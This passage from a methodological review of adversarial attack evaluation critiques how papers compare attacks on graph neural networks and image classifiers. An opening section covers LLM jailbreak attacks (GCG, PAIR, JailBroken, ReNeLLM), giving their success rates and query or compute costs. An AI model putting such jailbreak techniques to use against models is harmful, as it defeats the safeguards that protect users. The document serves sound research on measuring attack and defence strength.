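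The unmodified request should get as many tries as the attack. If an attack gets five responses per request, Nguyen and colleagues recommend submitting the unmodified request both once and five times. Comparing the attack with the five plain repetitions then gives a fair estimate of what the attack's changes contribute.

Since the leader may depend on the number of tries, the best way to present the results is a curve of success rate against tries. One large batch of independent tries is enough to draw it. If c of n tries at a target succeeded, the probability that K of them, chosen at random, include at least one success is

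1 − C(n − c, K) ÷ C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. For example, if two of 100 tries succeeded, the estimate for ten tries is 19%. Averaging these estimates over all targets gives one point on the curve. The formula doesn't work for attacks that learn from earlier responses, because the order of their tries matters. For those, the researcher can record when each target first fell.

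Restarts don't replace repeated runs, because a hundred responses to each request still make up only one run if they all depend on the same model, settings and initial random choices. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) used both. They counted a request as broken if an attack succeeded within ten tries, which makes the tries part of the attack. They repeated the whole experiment with ten seeds to average the success rate, and the differences between seeds show how much that rate varies.

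### Equal tries can cost very different amounts

Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured how much computation each attack used. On a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, GCG needed an average of about 400 trillion arithmetic operations per request to break half of the requests. PAIR, which uses a second language model to revise its requests, needed 39 trillion, and JailBroken, which uses templates, needed 23 trillion. GCG needs so much computation because it runs 128 possible changes through the victim model before each response that counts as a try.

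The choice of measure can also change which attack looks stronger. On one version of the model Tulu 3, PAIR succeeded on 75% of requests within ten tries and JailBroken on 67%, but JailBroken needed about half as much computation as PAIR to succeed on half of the requests.

He and colleagues prefer to limit calls to the victim, since companies that host models can restrict or ban accounts that send many suspicious requests, and outsiders can't measure how much computation those models use. The drawback is that this doesn't limit calls to other models. In their results, an attack called ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate, 98.7%, with an average of only 3.9 calls to the victim. But it may call a second language model many times to rewrite a request before sending it, so they count those calls separately.

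Which resource to hold equal depends on what limits the attacker. For a hosted model that might block the attacker, the natural limit is the number of calls to the victim. An attacker who has downloaded the model can call it without restriction, so computation is the better measure.

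## What did graph attack papers leave unequal?

Ngo and colleagues re-tested six published attacks, each from a different paper. The groups that invented them had used different victims, targets, numbers of runs and rival attacks in their tests. Some of the attacks are also closely related, which makes large differences between them less plausible.

### How the six attacks choose edges

All six use a surrogate to look for damaging changes. They differ in which changes they consider and how they search among them.

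Nettack repeatedly scores each permitted change and makes the most damaging one. It permits only changes that keep the distribution of links per node roughly the same, so that the attack is hard to notice.

FGA, the fast gradient attack, replaces this scoring with a gradient, which estimates how much the surrogate's loss would rise if each possible link became slightly stronger or weaker. FGA then flips the links with the largest estimated increases. This is quick but imprecise, because a gradient describes only very small changes, while a flip adds or removes a whole link.

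The graph version of PGD gives every possible flip a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts these numbers in many small steps. After each step it scales them back so that the expected number of flips stays within the budget. It then draws several sets of flips, using the numbers as probabilities, and keeps the most damaging set within the budget. An attack on a whole graph needs one number for every pair of nodes, or 3.7 million on Cora and 194 million on PubMed. PR-BCD makes this approach workable on large graphs by handling one random block of possible flips at a time. SGA saves computation by using only a small subgraph around the target.

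*GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the newest of the six attacks. It scores changes to the graph with the same simplified GCN as Nettack but considers far fewer changes. It counts how often each node occupies each of 73 possible positions, called orbits, in the graph's connected groups of five nodes. It considers only links between the target and nodes whose two most common positions are orbits 15 and 18. These orbits lie at the end of a chain, three or four steps from another end. Nodes with this pattern tend to be far from the target, so they are more likely to have a different label. About a quarter of Cora's nodes qualify.

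A large lead for GOttack over Nettack would be surprising when the budget is one edge. Alom and colleagues found that Nettack's first change already involved one of these nodes for 77% of targets on Cora and 97.5% on Polblogs, a network of political blogs. A shorter list of candidates can't contain a change that scores higher on the surrogate than the best one on the full list. A lead would therefore need another explanation, such as Nettack's ban on noticeable changes, or changes that work better on the victim than expected from their scores. Alom and colleagues acknowledge that a more exhaustive search could in theory match GOttack's success with more computation.

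### How the inventors tested their attacks

In an appendix, Ngo and colleagues list how the inventors of each attack evaluated it.

| Attack | Victims | Victims' settings | Splits or runs | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | GCN | Fixed | Five, no standard deviations | By confidence and at random |
| FGA | Several | Unclear | Unclear | At random, based on labels |
| PGD | GCN | Unclear | Five, with standard deviations | Not listed |
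| PR-BCD | Several | Fixed | Three | Similar to Nettack's |
| SGA | Several | Unclear | Unclear | At random |
| GOttack | Three undefended, four defended | Fixed | No variation in splits | Same as Nettack's |

They add that the splits for Nettack and PGD and the original evaluation code for FGA are not public, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly.

The list doesn't always match the original papers. It shows a GCN as Nettack's only victim model, but Zügner and colleagues also reported that their attack transfers to other kinds of model. It shows GOttack's splits as fixed, but Alom and colleagues report averaging over five "random initializations/splits". That phrase could mean five seeds on one split, which would agree with the list. Four of the benchmark's five authors also wrote the GOttack paper, so they are in a good position to know whether the splits changed, and they criticise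 their own earlier work as well as other people's.

The list also has almost nothing on how the inventors configured rival attacks. Its only remark about rivals is that PR-BCD's inventors, who were interested in large graphs, left out Nettack and FGA even on small graphs. To rank PR-BCD against Nettack from their original papers, a reader would have had to compare rates from different set-ups.

Nettack's way of choosing targets became the usual one. It selects 40 nodes that the victim model classifies correctly: the ten classified with the highest confidence, the ten with the lowest, and 20 at random. Well-connected nodes are harder to attack, and this selection may include few of them. If every attack in a paper is tested on the same 40 nodes, none has an unfair advantage, but all may look stronger than they would on a graph whose nodes have many links.

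Some ways of choosing targets treat attacks differently. In *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations*, Fan, Jin and colleagues (2021) proposed GEAttack, an attack designed to mislead a model while hiding its changes from software that explains the model's predictions. They first attacked 40 nodes with FGA and recorded the wrong labels it produced. They then measured final performance on the nodes FGA had fooled, using those wrong labels as the goal. On ACM, a network that links papers with a shared author, GEAttack succeeded on 100% of targets and FGA on 67.5%.

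FGA should also score 100% on nodes it has already fooled, so its lower figure probably covers all 40 nodes. In that case GEAttack's figure covers only about 27 nodes per run, all known to be vulnerable, so the 32.5-point gap is no evidence that GEAttack is stronger. Fan and colleagues' main claim, that GEAttack's changes are harder to spot, doesn't depend on this gap.

### GOttack's five-point lead

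Alom and colleagues compared GOttack with Nettack, FGA, SGA, PR-BCD and random changes. They used five graphs and three undefended victims (GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN), for a total of 15 tests. They trained the models at a fixed learning rate of 0.01 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). Every attack used a GCN as its surrogate except SGA, which used the simplified GCN its inventors recommend. In describing the experiments, they mention no search over any attack's own settings.

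They report an overall misclassification rate of 52.08% for GOttack and 47.02% for Nettack, which they rank second, when each attack can flip one edge. Both figures are medians of the 15 results, and an attack other than GOttack ranks first by mean.

| Attack | Median of 15 tests (%) | Mean of 15 tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GOttack | 52.1 | 45.9 |
| Nettack | 47.0 | 44.8 |
| SGA | 47.0 | 46.3 |
| FGA | 40.1 | 38.1 |
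| PR-BCD | 36.1 | 34.8 |
| Random | 14.0 | 13.2 |

The median doesn't reflect how badly GOttack did in its worst tests. On Cora with a GIN victim, for example, GOttack reached 37% and SGA reached 57%. GOttack's lead over SGA in the 16 tests on defended models also depends on the choice of average. It is ahead by 33.1% to 32.5% on the median but behind by 32.3% to 32.5% on the mean.

Alom and colleagues also count wins, and credit GOttack with the highest rate in seven of the 15 undefended tests. Its lead was three points in one of these and at most 0.65 points in the other six, one of which was an exact tie. Differences this small mean nothing here, because the printed decimals are unreliable. With 40 targets and five runs, each rate is a count out of 200 and should be a multiple of half a point, but almost none of the printed rates is. Most of the decimals appear to be misplaced standard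 deviations. For example, the main table gives Nettack's rate against a GCN on Cora as 34.06%, while the appendix gives it as 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.06. Without the decimals, GOttack wins two tests outright and shares first place in five, while SGA wins four outright.

On Polblogs with a GraphSAGE victim, the rival attack PR-BCD succeeded on 8% of targets, about half the 15% that random changes achieved. Alom and colleagues call its low rates surprising. Against a GCN on the same graph, PR-BCD had the highest rate of any attack, 42%, so its changes may transfer poorly to victims that differ from its surrogate. Poor settings could also explain the low rates. A search over PR-BCD's settings would have helped to separate these explanations.

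The speed claim has a similar problem. According to the abstract, GOttack needs about 55% of the time of the fastest competing attack. That ratio fits the comparison with Nettack on BlogCatalog, a network of bloggers, where GOttack took 512 seconds and Nettack took 917, but FGA took only 223 seconds on the same graph. Across the five graphs, the median time was 140 seconds for GOttack and 68 for SGA.

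### Who searched the rivals' settings?

Repeated runs are common in papers on graph attacks, but descriptions of tuning the competing attacks are hard to find. The clearest case of one-sided tuning is *GANI* (2022), which presents an attack that adds fake nodes to a graph. The attack uses a genetic algorithm, which searches by combining and randomly altering its best solutions so far. *GANI* tuned the rates of combination and alteration by grid search but ran the other attacks on their default settings, and it averaged the results over five splits.

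The perturbation budgets in the same experiment favored the baselines instead. Nettack and Metattack (an attack on the whole graph by the Nettack group) could effectively change twice as many links as GANI because of how their fake nodes received their first links. This would make a win for GANI more impressive, but nobody knows how far the extra links made up for the missing search.

Two other papers on fake-node attacks, *Let Graph be the Go Board* (2022) and *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025), also report using rivals' default or recommended settings. *GRAPHTEXTACK* states that the baselines received no further tuning. It reports reproducing their performance on each dataset where necessary, a check that can catch bugs but not settings that are poorly suited to the new test.

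*Let Graph be the Go Board* averages over ten seeds. Its attack generates both the fake node's features and its link, and in an extra test the researchers also gave the generated features to rival attacks. Weak rivals became much stronger, so some of the new attack's lead came from the features and not from a better choice of links. More runs of the original comparison could not have shown this.

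In *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2022) averaged 30 runs, more than any of the other papers here. They also gave a rival attack based on reinforcement learning the same loss function as their own to make the comparison fairer. But they describe no search over the rivals' settings, and it is unclear how many queries they allowed another rival, ZOO. Their own attack makes one query per step and has 50 queries by default. By their count, ZOO needs two queries per node for each step, or 5,416 on Cora, so it couldn't complete a single step with 50 queries, and if it had 50 steps, it used thousands of times as many queries as the new attack.

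A baseline can also be at a disadvantage when it is tested under conditions it wasn't designed for. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) repeats its experiments ten times and reports the mean and variance. One of its baselines, EpoAtk, was originally a white-box attack, which the researchers adapted to a gray-box test. This is a reasonable way to measure how well EpoAtk works with less information, but its published settings came from a different task.

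A paper can report a grid search without showing that the rival attacks were tuned. *Devil's Hand* (2025), on poisoning graphs whose users add noise to protect their privacy, describes a grid of three learning rates, four weight decays and four dropout rates. These 48 combinations are settings for training models rather than for the attacks, and the researchers selected models by validation loss. Fan and colleagues list values for five settings, which would make 26,460 combinations, and write that they tuned "all the models" on validation data. At least two of those settings exist only in their own attack, GEAttack. Fan and colleagues otherwise used default settings, so readers can't tell whether they ran any search for the rival attacks.

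*Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026), which studies defences against attackers who change the labels of training nodes, comes closer to equal treatment. It gives its own method, CoLAT, and every competing defence 50 tuning trials each, chooses settings on validation data and averages over five seeds. It also publishes the search ranges, so readers can work out how much of each grid 50 trials cover. All methods share 81 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. One competitor, PIGNN, has no other settings, so 50 different trials would cover 62% of its grid. Another, RTGNN, has three more settings and 3,888 combinations in total, so 50 trials cover about 1%. CoLAT has 729 combinations. Attack papers could use the same design with little change.

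### Older warnings from ordinary graph learning

Researchers comparing graph neural networks on clean data had already run into these problems. In 2018, the year Nettack appeared, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues published *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, on node classification. Ngo and colleagues credit them with showing that how nodes are split into training, validation and test sets significantly affects how models rank. A model with a small lead on one split can lose it on another. Günnemann, who co-invented Nettack, also co-wrote the paper.

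On a graph, a new split changes both which nodes a model learns from and which parts of the graph are easy to classify, because nodes close to a labelled node are often easier. With 10% of Cora for training, a model learns from about 270 labelled papers, and a different 270 may suit a different model. This variation affects an attack comparison through both the surrogate and the victim.

Errica, Podda and colleagues addressed another problem in *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2020), where the task is to label whole graphs. They insisted on keeping model selection separate from the final test, so that the search can't fit chance features of the test set (see the second section).

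In an attack experiment, this means choosing the victim's settings before seeing how well any attack works against it. Suppose two attacks are equally good on average, but the gap between them varies across victim configurations with a standard deviation of three points. A researcher who tries ten configurations and reports the one where the new attack looks best can expect a lead of about 1.54 × 3 = 4.6 points. The comparison would still look fair, because both attacks faced the same victim.

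Errica later joined the 2026 benchmark, which adopts this separation. In its pseudocode, however, the routine that compares configurations passes the test nodes to the training function where it should pass the validation nodes. This is probably a misprint, since according to the text, selection uses only training and validation data, but the released code is worth checking before reusing the procedure.

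### Defences that faced weak attacks

Researchers who propose a defence also gain from weak attacks, because a new defence looks good if every attack in the test is weak.

Mujkanovic and colleagues took the seven defences they re-tested from their survey of 49 papers. Almost none of those papers had tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The team sorted the defences by method and usually chose the most cited of each type. They chose them before running any experiments and reported every result, so they didn't select defences because they had failed. The other 42 could still do better, although many rely on similar ideas.

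All seven defenses were much less robust than their inventors had reported. On Cora ML, another citation network, some did worse than an undefended GCN. An attacker trying to lower accuracy across the whole test set could change 5% of the edges after training or 2.5% before it. An attacker trying to mislead the model about one node could change as many edges as that node had.

SVD-GCN is the defence from the first section whose accuracy fell to 24% and 9%. It replaces the table of links with a simplified version that keeps the graph's broad patterns and drops fine detail. Its inventors had noticed that Nettack's changes mostly affect the fine detail. Standard Nettack therefore wastes its budget on links that SVD-GCN filters out, which makes the defence look strong. Mujkanovic and colleagues weighted each possible change by how well it would survive the simplification. The same weights can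 be added to Nettack's scoring, so standard Nettack's poor results against this defence reflect a mismatch that can be fixed.

Even the non-adaptive attacks in their experiments were stronger than those that defence papers typically use. A defence tested against the weaker Adam version of Metattack, which the first section mentioned, could appear more robust simply because of the attack's optimizer. The choice of loss function can also weaken an attack, since some losses let it waste its budget on nodes the model already mislabels.

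The defence ProGNN learns a cleaned-up graph and the model's weights together, adjusting each in turn. Mujkanovic and colleagues used PGD to find changes to the graph that harmed a trained ProGNN, then retrained ProGNN on the altered graph. The changes worked only if the retraining used the same random seed as the original training.

Researchers who tested their attack with one seed throughout would report that it was strong, but it would fail in practice because a real attacker can't normally choose the victim's seed. Researchers who tested their defence with a new seed would see the attack fail and might wrongly credit the defence. Averaging over new seeds would correct the first mistake but not the second, since the attack would fail every time. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by improving the attack. They trained several clean models with different seeds and ran PGD against a randomly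 chosen one at each step, which favours changes that work on all of them.

Whether defences should have to face adaptive attacks depends on the claim being tested. Ngo and colleagues mostly leave such attacks out because they want to model a practical contest in which neither side knows the other's method. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that non-adaptive attacks are relevant to security, since a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model, but they want the tightest possible upper bound on a defence's robustness. Neither position justifies running an attack with poor settings, because even an attacker who knows nothing about the defence can try Metattack with both optimizers on a surrogate and keep the one that works better.

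## How much do settings, code and query budgets change image attacks?

Papers on graph attacks rarely describe tuning the baselines, so nobody knows how much a proper hyperparameter search would have changed their rankings. Researchers who attack image classifiers have measured such effects directly by changing an attack's settings, switching to another library's code, or limiting the computation.

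Most of these attacks belong to one of two families. A fixed-budget attack, such as PGD, searches for a change that causes an error without exceeding a set size limit. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Researchers measure the size of a change by the number of altered values (ℓ0), the sum of the sizes of all the changes (ℓ1), the straight-line distance between the two images (ℓ2) or the largest single change (ℓ∞).

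### A learning rate wrong by a factor of ten

The Carlini-Wagner attack, published in 2016, was for years the standard minimum-norm attack under ℓ2. It adjusts the image by gradient descent to reduce a weighted sum of the size of the change and a measure of how far the model's score for the correct label exceeds its score for any other.

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, proposed a new attack and searched the settings of competing attacks unusually thoroughly. They ran up to 96 configurations of the Carlini-Wagner attack on each of six models, with five repetitions. Carlini-Wagner typically needed a change of 3.24 to fool a handwritten-digit model trained to resist attack, while the new attack needed 1.15, and poor tuning is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

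They also measured how much worse attacks do with a smaller search. For each image, they took the smallest change found in 40 tries (eight settings, with five repetitions each). Compared with that, the attacks did about 4% worse with one setting and five repetitions, and 15 to 19% worse with one setting and one repetition. Repetitions therefore mattered more than extra settings here, though the single setting seems to have been a good one for each model. Carlini-Wagner did a further 16% worse when it used the same setting for every model.

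A bad setting reduced performance far more. When the learning rate was ten times too large or too small, the Carlini-Wagner attack lost almost half its performance, and beyond that it stopped working. The new attack lost less than 15% when its main setting was wrong by a factor of 100. Running both attacks with carelessly guessed settings would therefore greatly overstate the difference between them.

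### Tuning can change which attack wins

In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) built A³, a tool that searches for the best attack on a given model. In one experiment, they ran four older attacks (PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and the one-step FGSM) with their libraries' default settings on nine defended CIFAR-10 models, then let A³ choose among the same four attacks and tune them. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still labels correctly under attack.

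The best tuned attack lowered robust accuracy by an average of 5.5 percentage points more than the best default attack. The largest drop in the table is 17.7 points, from 35.0% to 17.3%. The text gives the largest improvement as 17.3%, which appears to be a slip. On three of the nine models, tuning gained 0.3 points or less.

The average hides a change in the ranking.

| Attack | Models on which it was best with default settings | Models on which it was best after the search |
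|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4 | 7 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2 | 1 |
| DeepFool | 2 | 1 |
| FGSM | 1 | 0 |

No attack was clearly the strongest with default settings, but PGD usually was after tuning. On the four models where PGD was best both before and after tuning, tuning improved it by 6 to 18 points. Some of that gain came from extra computation, because the tuned versions typically took more than 60 steps instead of 40. They also took larger steps, about a tenth of the perturbation limit instead of a fortieth.

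A³ limits computation by narrowing its search in stages, similar to the two-stage search described earlier. It tests 64 configurations on 100 images, then the best 16 on 200 images, and then the best four of those on 400.

### Searching the loss, optimiser and schedule together

An attack's loss function and optimiser matter as well as its numerical settings. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) rebuilt FMN, a minimum-norm attack, so that its parts are interchangeable. They allowed three loss functions and four ways of controlling the steps: plain gradient descent with either of two step-size schedules, or one of two optimisers that adapt their own steps. They ran 32 trials of Bayesian search for each of the 12 combinations, or 384 trials per model. They tuned on one set of images and tested on 1,000 others.

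On nine CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attack, the top-ranked configuration lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 points compared with default FMN. Much of this improvement seems to come from changing numeric settings alone. On three of the models, the search's three best configurations included FMN's original combination of loss, optimiser and schedule, with a learning rate 5 to 16 times smaller than the default. That version lowered robust accuracy by 1.9, 2.6 and 3.1 points, compared with 1.9, 3.9 and 3.4 for the top-ranked configuration. The rebuilt code also scales gradients differently, which may account for some of the improvement.

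These gains are smaller than those Yao and colleagues found for PGD, but large enough to change a ranking. Mura and colleagues compared FMN with APGD, a newer version of PGD, which they ran untuned with two loss functions. Default FMN trailed the better APGD run on all nine models, by 1.9 to 3.3 points. The top-ranked tuned FMN won on four models, lost on four and tied on one.

Mura and colleagues report a better result for FMN, which beat APGD on all but two models. However, they compared the best of three tuned FMN configurations on the test images with the best of two untuned APGD runs. Most of the gaps are also under one point, which is small for a test on 1,000 images. For three ImageNet models, they report only the top-ranked FMN configuration, which beat APGD on each by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

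The top-ranked configuration failed to beat APGD on five CIFAR-10 models. On two of them, its learning rate was the lowest in the published search range, so including lower values might have helped.

The search also takes time. For a batch of 128 images, 32 trials took 263 seconds, compared with about 7.5 seconds for one run of FMN. In a separate speed test, FMN found minimum changes in about 5 seconds and APGD took about 15 seconds to roughly match them, but the 5 seconds can't include the tuning.

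### Attacks that adjust themselves

Auto-PGD (APGD), introduced by Croce and Hein in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), avoids much of this tuning. Ordinary PGD uses one step size throughout. If the steps are too large, the attack keeps overshooting the best point, and if they are too small, it may run out of steps before getting there. APGD halves the step size when progress on the loss stalls. It also adjusts to the planned number of steps, so a longer run has more time for large steps before it refines the result.

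Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD at several fixed step sizes, with and without momentum. The fixed-step versions soon levelled off, while APGD kept improving and generally ended with a higher loss and lower robust accuracy. When Yao and colleagues plotted the results of their search on one model, PGD's scores varied widely with its settings, while APGD's were very stable.

An attack like this makes comparisons easier because its default settings are likely to be close to its best. If a new attack needs a long search for good settings to match it, readers can see how much the search helped.

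APGD also seems to be better than PGD when both can be tuned. Yao and colleagues ran A³ on 24 defences with eight kinds of attack to choose from. It put APGD first on 18 defences and PGD first on two. But the search tries promising attacks more often, which favours an attack that does well early over one that needs many tries.

Calling APGD "parameter-free" is still an exaggeration, because the user chooses a loss function, a number of steps and a number of restarts. A³ searches over all three. The effect of these choices depends on the defence. On five leading models trained on adversarial examples, A³'s result differed by at most 0.08 points from that of AutoAttack, a fixed test in which Croce and Hein combined two versions of APGD with two other attacks. On ten of the other defences, A³ found 3 to 51 points more errors than AutoAttack, partly by changing the loss function and by removing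 parts of the defence while it built the attack.

### AttackBench: 2,000 passes for every attack

The studies so far compared a few attacks each. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) tested 20 under one set of rules, using the original code where it was available and the versions in six public libraries. Each implementation counted once for every measure of perturbation size it supports, which gave 102 entries.

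Cinà and colleagues attacked five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, some undefended and some robust. They ran all 102 entries on the CIFAR-10 models and 35 on the ImageNet models. They report 815 experiments in total, but these figures add up to 650 (5 × 102 + 4 × 35).

Each attack can use at most 2,000 passes per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the model's prediction, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. An attack that needs one of each per step can therefore take 1,000 steps. Counting passes is fairer than counting steps because some attacks need several passes per step.

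Cinà and colleagues enforce the limit without changing the attack's code, by wrapping the victim model in a program that counts the passes. Once an attack has used 2,000, the wrapper returns only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can't make further progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful change so far, because some attack code returns its last attempt even when an earlier one was better.

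Fixed-budget attacks don't look for the smallest change, so the benchmark runs them with ten different limits per image to search for it. It doubles the limit after a failure and halves it after a success until it has a range, then narrows that range. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, which leaves about 100 steps for each.

All other settings stay at their defaults, so in terms of the four ideas of fairness described earlier, AttackBench compares attacks as published.

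### The optimality score

The benchmark doesn't rank attacks by success at a single perturbation limit. It uses the robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy ρ(ε) against the limit ε. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy ρ and falls as the limit grows. A stronger attack makes it fall sooner, leaving a smaller area underneath:

area = ∫ ρ(ε) dε, from 0 to ε₀

To judge how small the area could be, Cinà and colleagues build a reference from all the attacks together, taking the smallest successful change that any of them found for each image. The upper limit ε₀ is the point where the reference has broken every image. The score is then

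optimality = (ρε₀ − attack's area) ÷ (ρε₀ − reference area)

An attack scores 1, or 100%, if it matches the reference on every image, and 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀. Its global optimality is its average score over all the victims.

For example, suppose a model labels four images correctly, and two attacks need changes of the following sizes.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
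| Attack A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Attack B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Reference | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Here ρ is 1 and ε₀ is 4. The area under each curve is the average size of the change, with anything above 4 counted as 4. This is 2.5 for both attacks and 2.25 for the reference, so both attacks score (4 − 2.5) ÷ (4 − 2.25) = 86%. But B does better at a limit of 2, where it breaks three images to A's two, and A does better at 1 or 4. The score averages over these differences, which is useful for a general ranking but may mislead someone who cares about one limit.

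An attack can also score high when it needs much larger changes than the reference. If ε₀ is ten times the reference's average change, an attack that needs 50% larger changes than the reference still scores about 94%, since (10 − 1.5) ÷ (10 − 1) = 0.944.

The leading attacks, with their scores in per cent, were as follows.

| Measure of size | CIFAR-10, first and second | ImageNet, first and second |
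|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2, APGD-ℓ1 90.9 | APGD-ℓ1 98.0, PDPGD 97.3 |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9, APGD 92.9 | DDN 98.6, APGDt 98.1 |
| ℓ∞ | APGDt 97.6, APGD 97.5 | APGDt 99.2, PDPGD and FMN 98.2 |

APGDt aims APGD at several wrong labels in turn and keeps the best result, and APGD-ℓ1 adapts APGD to ℓ1. σ-zero leads by a large margin, but several other leads are too small to mean much. Cinà and colleagues report using no significance tests.

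### The same attack in different code

Scores often differed more between versions of the same attack than between different attacks. The next table gives the average scores over the five CIFAR-10 models under ℓ2, calculated from the results for each model.

| Attack | Highest-scoring code (%) | Lowest-scoring working code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BIM, an early form of PGD | Foolbox 88.3 | ART 22.6 |
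| FMN | AdvLib 90.8 | Foolbox 53.9 |
| PGD | TorchAttacks 83.0 | AdvLib 54.7 |
| APGD | Inventors' code 92.9 | ART 71.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner | AdvLib 81.8 | TorchAttacks 64.8 |

No single library is a safe source for every attack. AdvLib has the best implementation of FMN but the worst of PGD, and Foolbox has the best of BIM but the worst of FMN. An author who took every rival attack from one library could therefore seriously handicap some of them without changing any settings.

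In the best-known example, APGD under ℓ1 scores 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the inventors' code but about 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute the drop to restarts, since ART restarts the attack five times by default and the inventors' code runs it once. Extra restarts normally raise the success rate, but here they use up the shared query budget. If the attack tries ten perturbation limits at 200 passes per run, five restarts can use 1,000 passes on one limit. The attack may be cut off after two limits, before it reaches the small ones.

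This comparison isn't quite like for like, because the 90.9% is for APGD-ℓ1, which the benchmark lists as a separate attack. Under ℓ∞, both libraries run plain APGD, and the scores are 97.5% and 77.5%. The gap also varies with the model attacked. Under ℓ2, ART's version was within about two points of the inventors' version on two of the models and about 42 points behind on another.

On ImageNet, however, the inventors' code scored only 36.2% under ℓ2 and 39.1% under ℓ∞, compared with 95.9% and 97.0% for AdvLib. Cinà and colleagues point out that the two use different loss functions by default. The inventors' code uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, and AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio, which depends less on the scale of the model's outputs.

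The loss function is unlikely to explain the whole difference. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, the inventors' code scored 92.9% and the other version scored 90.8%. Mura and colleagues ran APGD with both losses on three other ImageNet models, and cross-entropy did slightly better on all three. One table in AttackBench also shows similar results for the two versions on ImageNet under ℓ2, which contradicts the paper's text. Running one library with both losses would help settle the question.

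ART's Carlini-Wagner attack wastes backward passes by computing separate gradients where one combined gradient would do. On one robust CIFAR-10 model, it used 476 forward and 1,523 backward passes and succeeded on 61% of images. The version in another library, CleverHans, used 1,000 of each and succeeded on 99%. With no limit on passes, the extra gradients would only have made ART's attack slower.

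Brendel and colleagues' attack did even worse. They had found it better than its rivals in almost every test, but Foolbox's version scored 30.9% under ℓ2, among the lowest results in the benchmark. The attack must start from an image that the model already gets wrong, and then moves towards the original. In their own experiments, Brendel and colleagues started from the nearest image with a different predicted label. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model in AttackBench, Foolbox's version used about 630 forward passes and no backward passes. It was credited with success on 5.4% of images, but the model mislabels 5.2% without any attack. These counts suggest that it used its forward passes searching for a starting image and rarely found one. On the one model where it regularly found a starting image, it scored 78.5%.

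Even batch size can change an attack's results. When TorchAttacks's APGD processed images in batches, it stopped after one forward pass, so it succeeded only on images the model already misclassified. The same attack scored 98.5% under ℓ∞ and tied for first place when it processed one image at a time.

An attack that does nothing should have an optimality of 0, but TorchAttacks's failed APGD has scores between 56% and 71% under ℓ2 in the tables. The scores of attacks that mostly fail are therefore unreliable, including the 30.9% for Foolbox's version of the Brendel attack, which is probably too high.

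### Is a benchmark of default settings fair?

Default settings avoid a search like the one for FMN, which would take hundreds of trials for each pairing of the 102 entries with the nine victims. They also limit favouritism, which matters because members of the AttackBench team invented σ-zero, DDN and FMN and wrote AdvLib.

Some attacks' default settings suit the benchmark's conditions better than others. Many papers on minimum-norm attacks already used 1,000 steps, which is what the benchmark's limit of 2,000 passes allows. Most versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, however, take up to 10,000 steps by default and repeat the whole run to find a good weight for the two parts of the loss. The limit would have stopped them long before they finished, so Cinà and colleagues shortened both the runs and the search for the weight.

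This fix was sensible, but it means the benchmark tests a Carlini-Wagner configuration that nobody had published as a default. Fixed-budget attacks also run with an adjusted number of steps, but ART's APGD kept its five restarts and did worse as a result. Testers can't always keep the published defaults and also apply a shared limit, and each time they make an exception, they are tuning the attack slightly.

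Default settings also favour attacks that adjust their own step size. Cinà and colleagues observe that none of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size, and conclude that shrinking the steps during a run leads to better results. This is plausible, and Croce and Hein's experiments support it. But fixed-step attacks depend more on a well-chosen step size, and AttackBench doesn't tune it. In the A³ study, tuning PGD lowered the measured robust accuracy by up to 17.7 points, so AttackBench probably understates PGD's strength.

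A benchmark with a limit of 50 passes instead of 2,000 could also rank the attacks differently. Brendel and colleagues found that their ℓ2 attack came close to its final result after 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini-Wagner often needed several hundred. Quick attacks leave most of the 2,000 passes unused, and two attacks that use the same number of passes can take very different times. On ImageNet under ℓ1, APGD-ℓ1 beat PDPGD by 0.7 points but took three times as long.

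The choice of models to attack matters as much. Under ℓ∞, AdvLib's version of the FAB attack averaged 97.8% on four of the CIFAR-10 models, close to the leaders. On the fifth, whose defence makes gradients misleading, it scored 0.6%, which lowers its average over all five to 78%. Whether FAB is strong or mediocre depends on how common such defences are among the models a tester expects to attack, which the five-model average doesn't measure.

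Finally, the reference depends on which attacks are in the benchmark. Suppose we add a third attack to the four-image example. It breaks image 4 with a change of 2.5 and does no better than the others on the remaining images. Image 4 is the hardest image, so it determines ε₀, which becomes 2.5. The scores of A and B then change from 86% each to 80% and 60%, although neither attack has changed. If a new attack doesn't change ε₀, it lowers the existing scores on any one model in proportion, so their order stays the same. It can still change the order of the averages across models, because it may lower the scores more on some models than on others.

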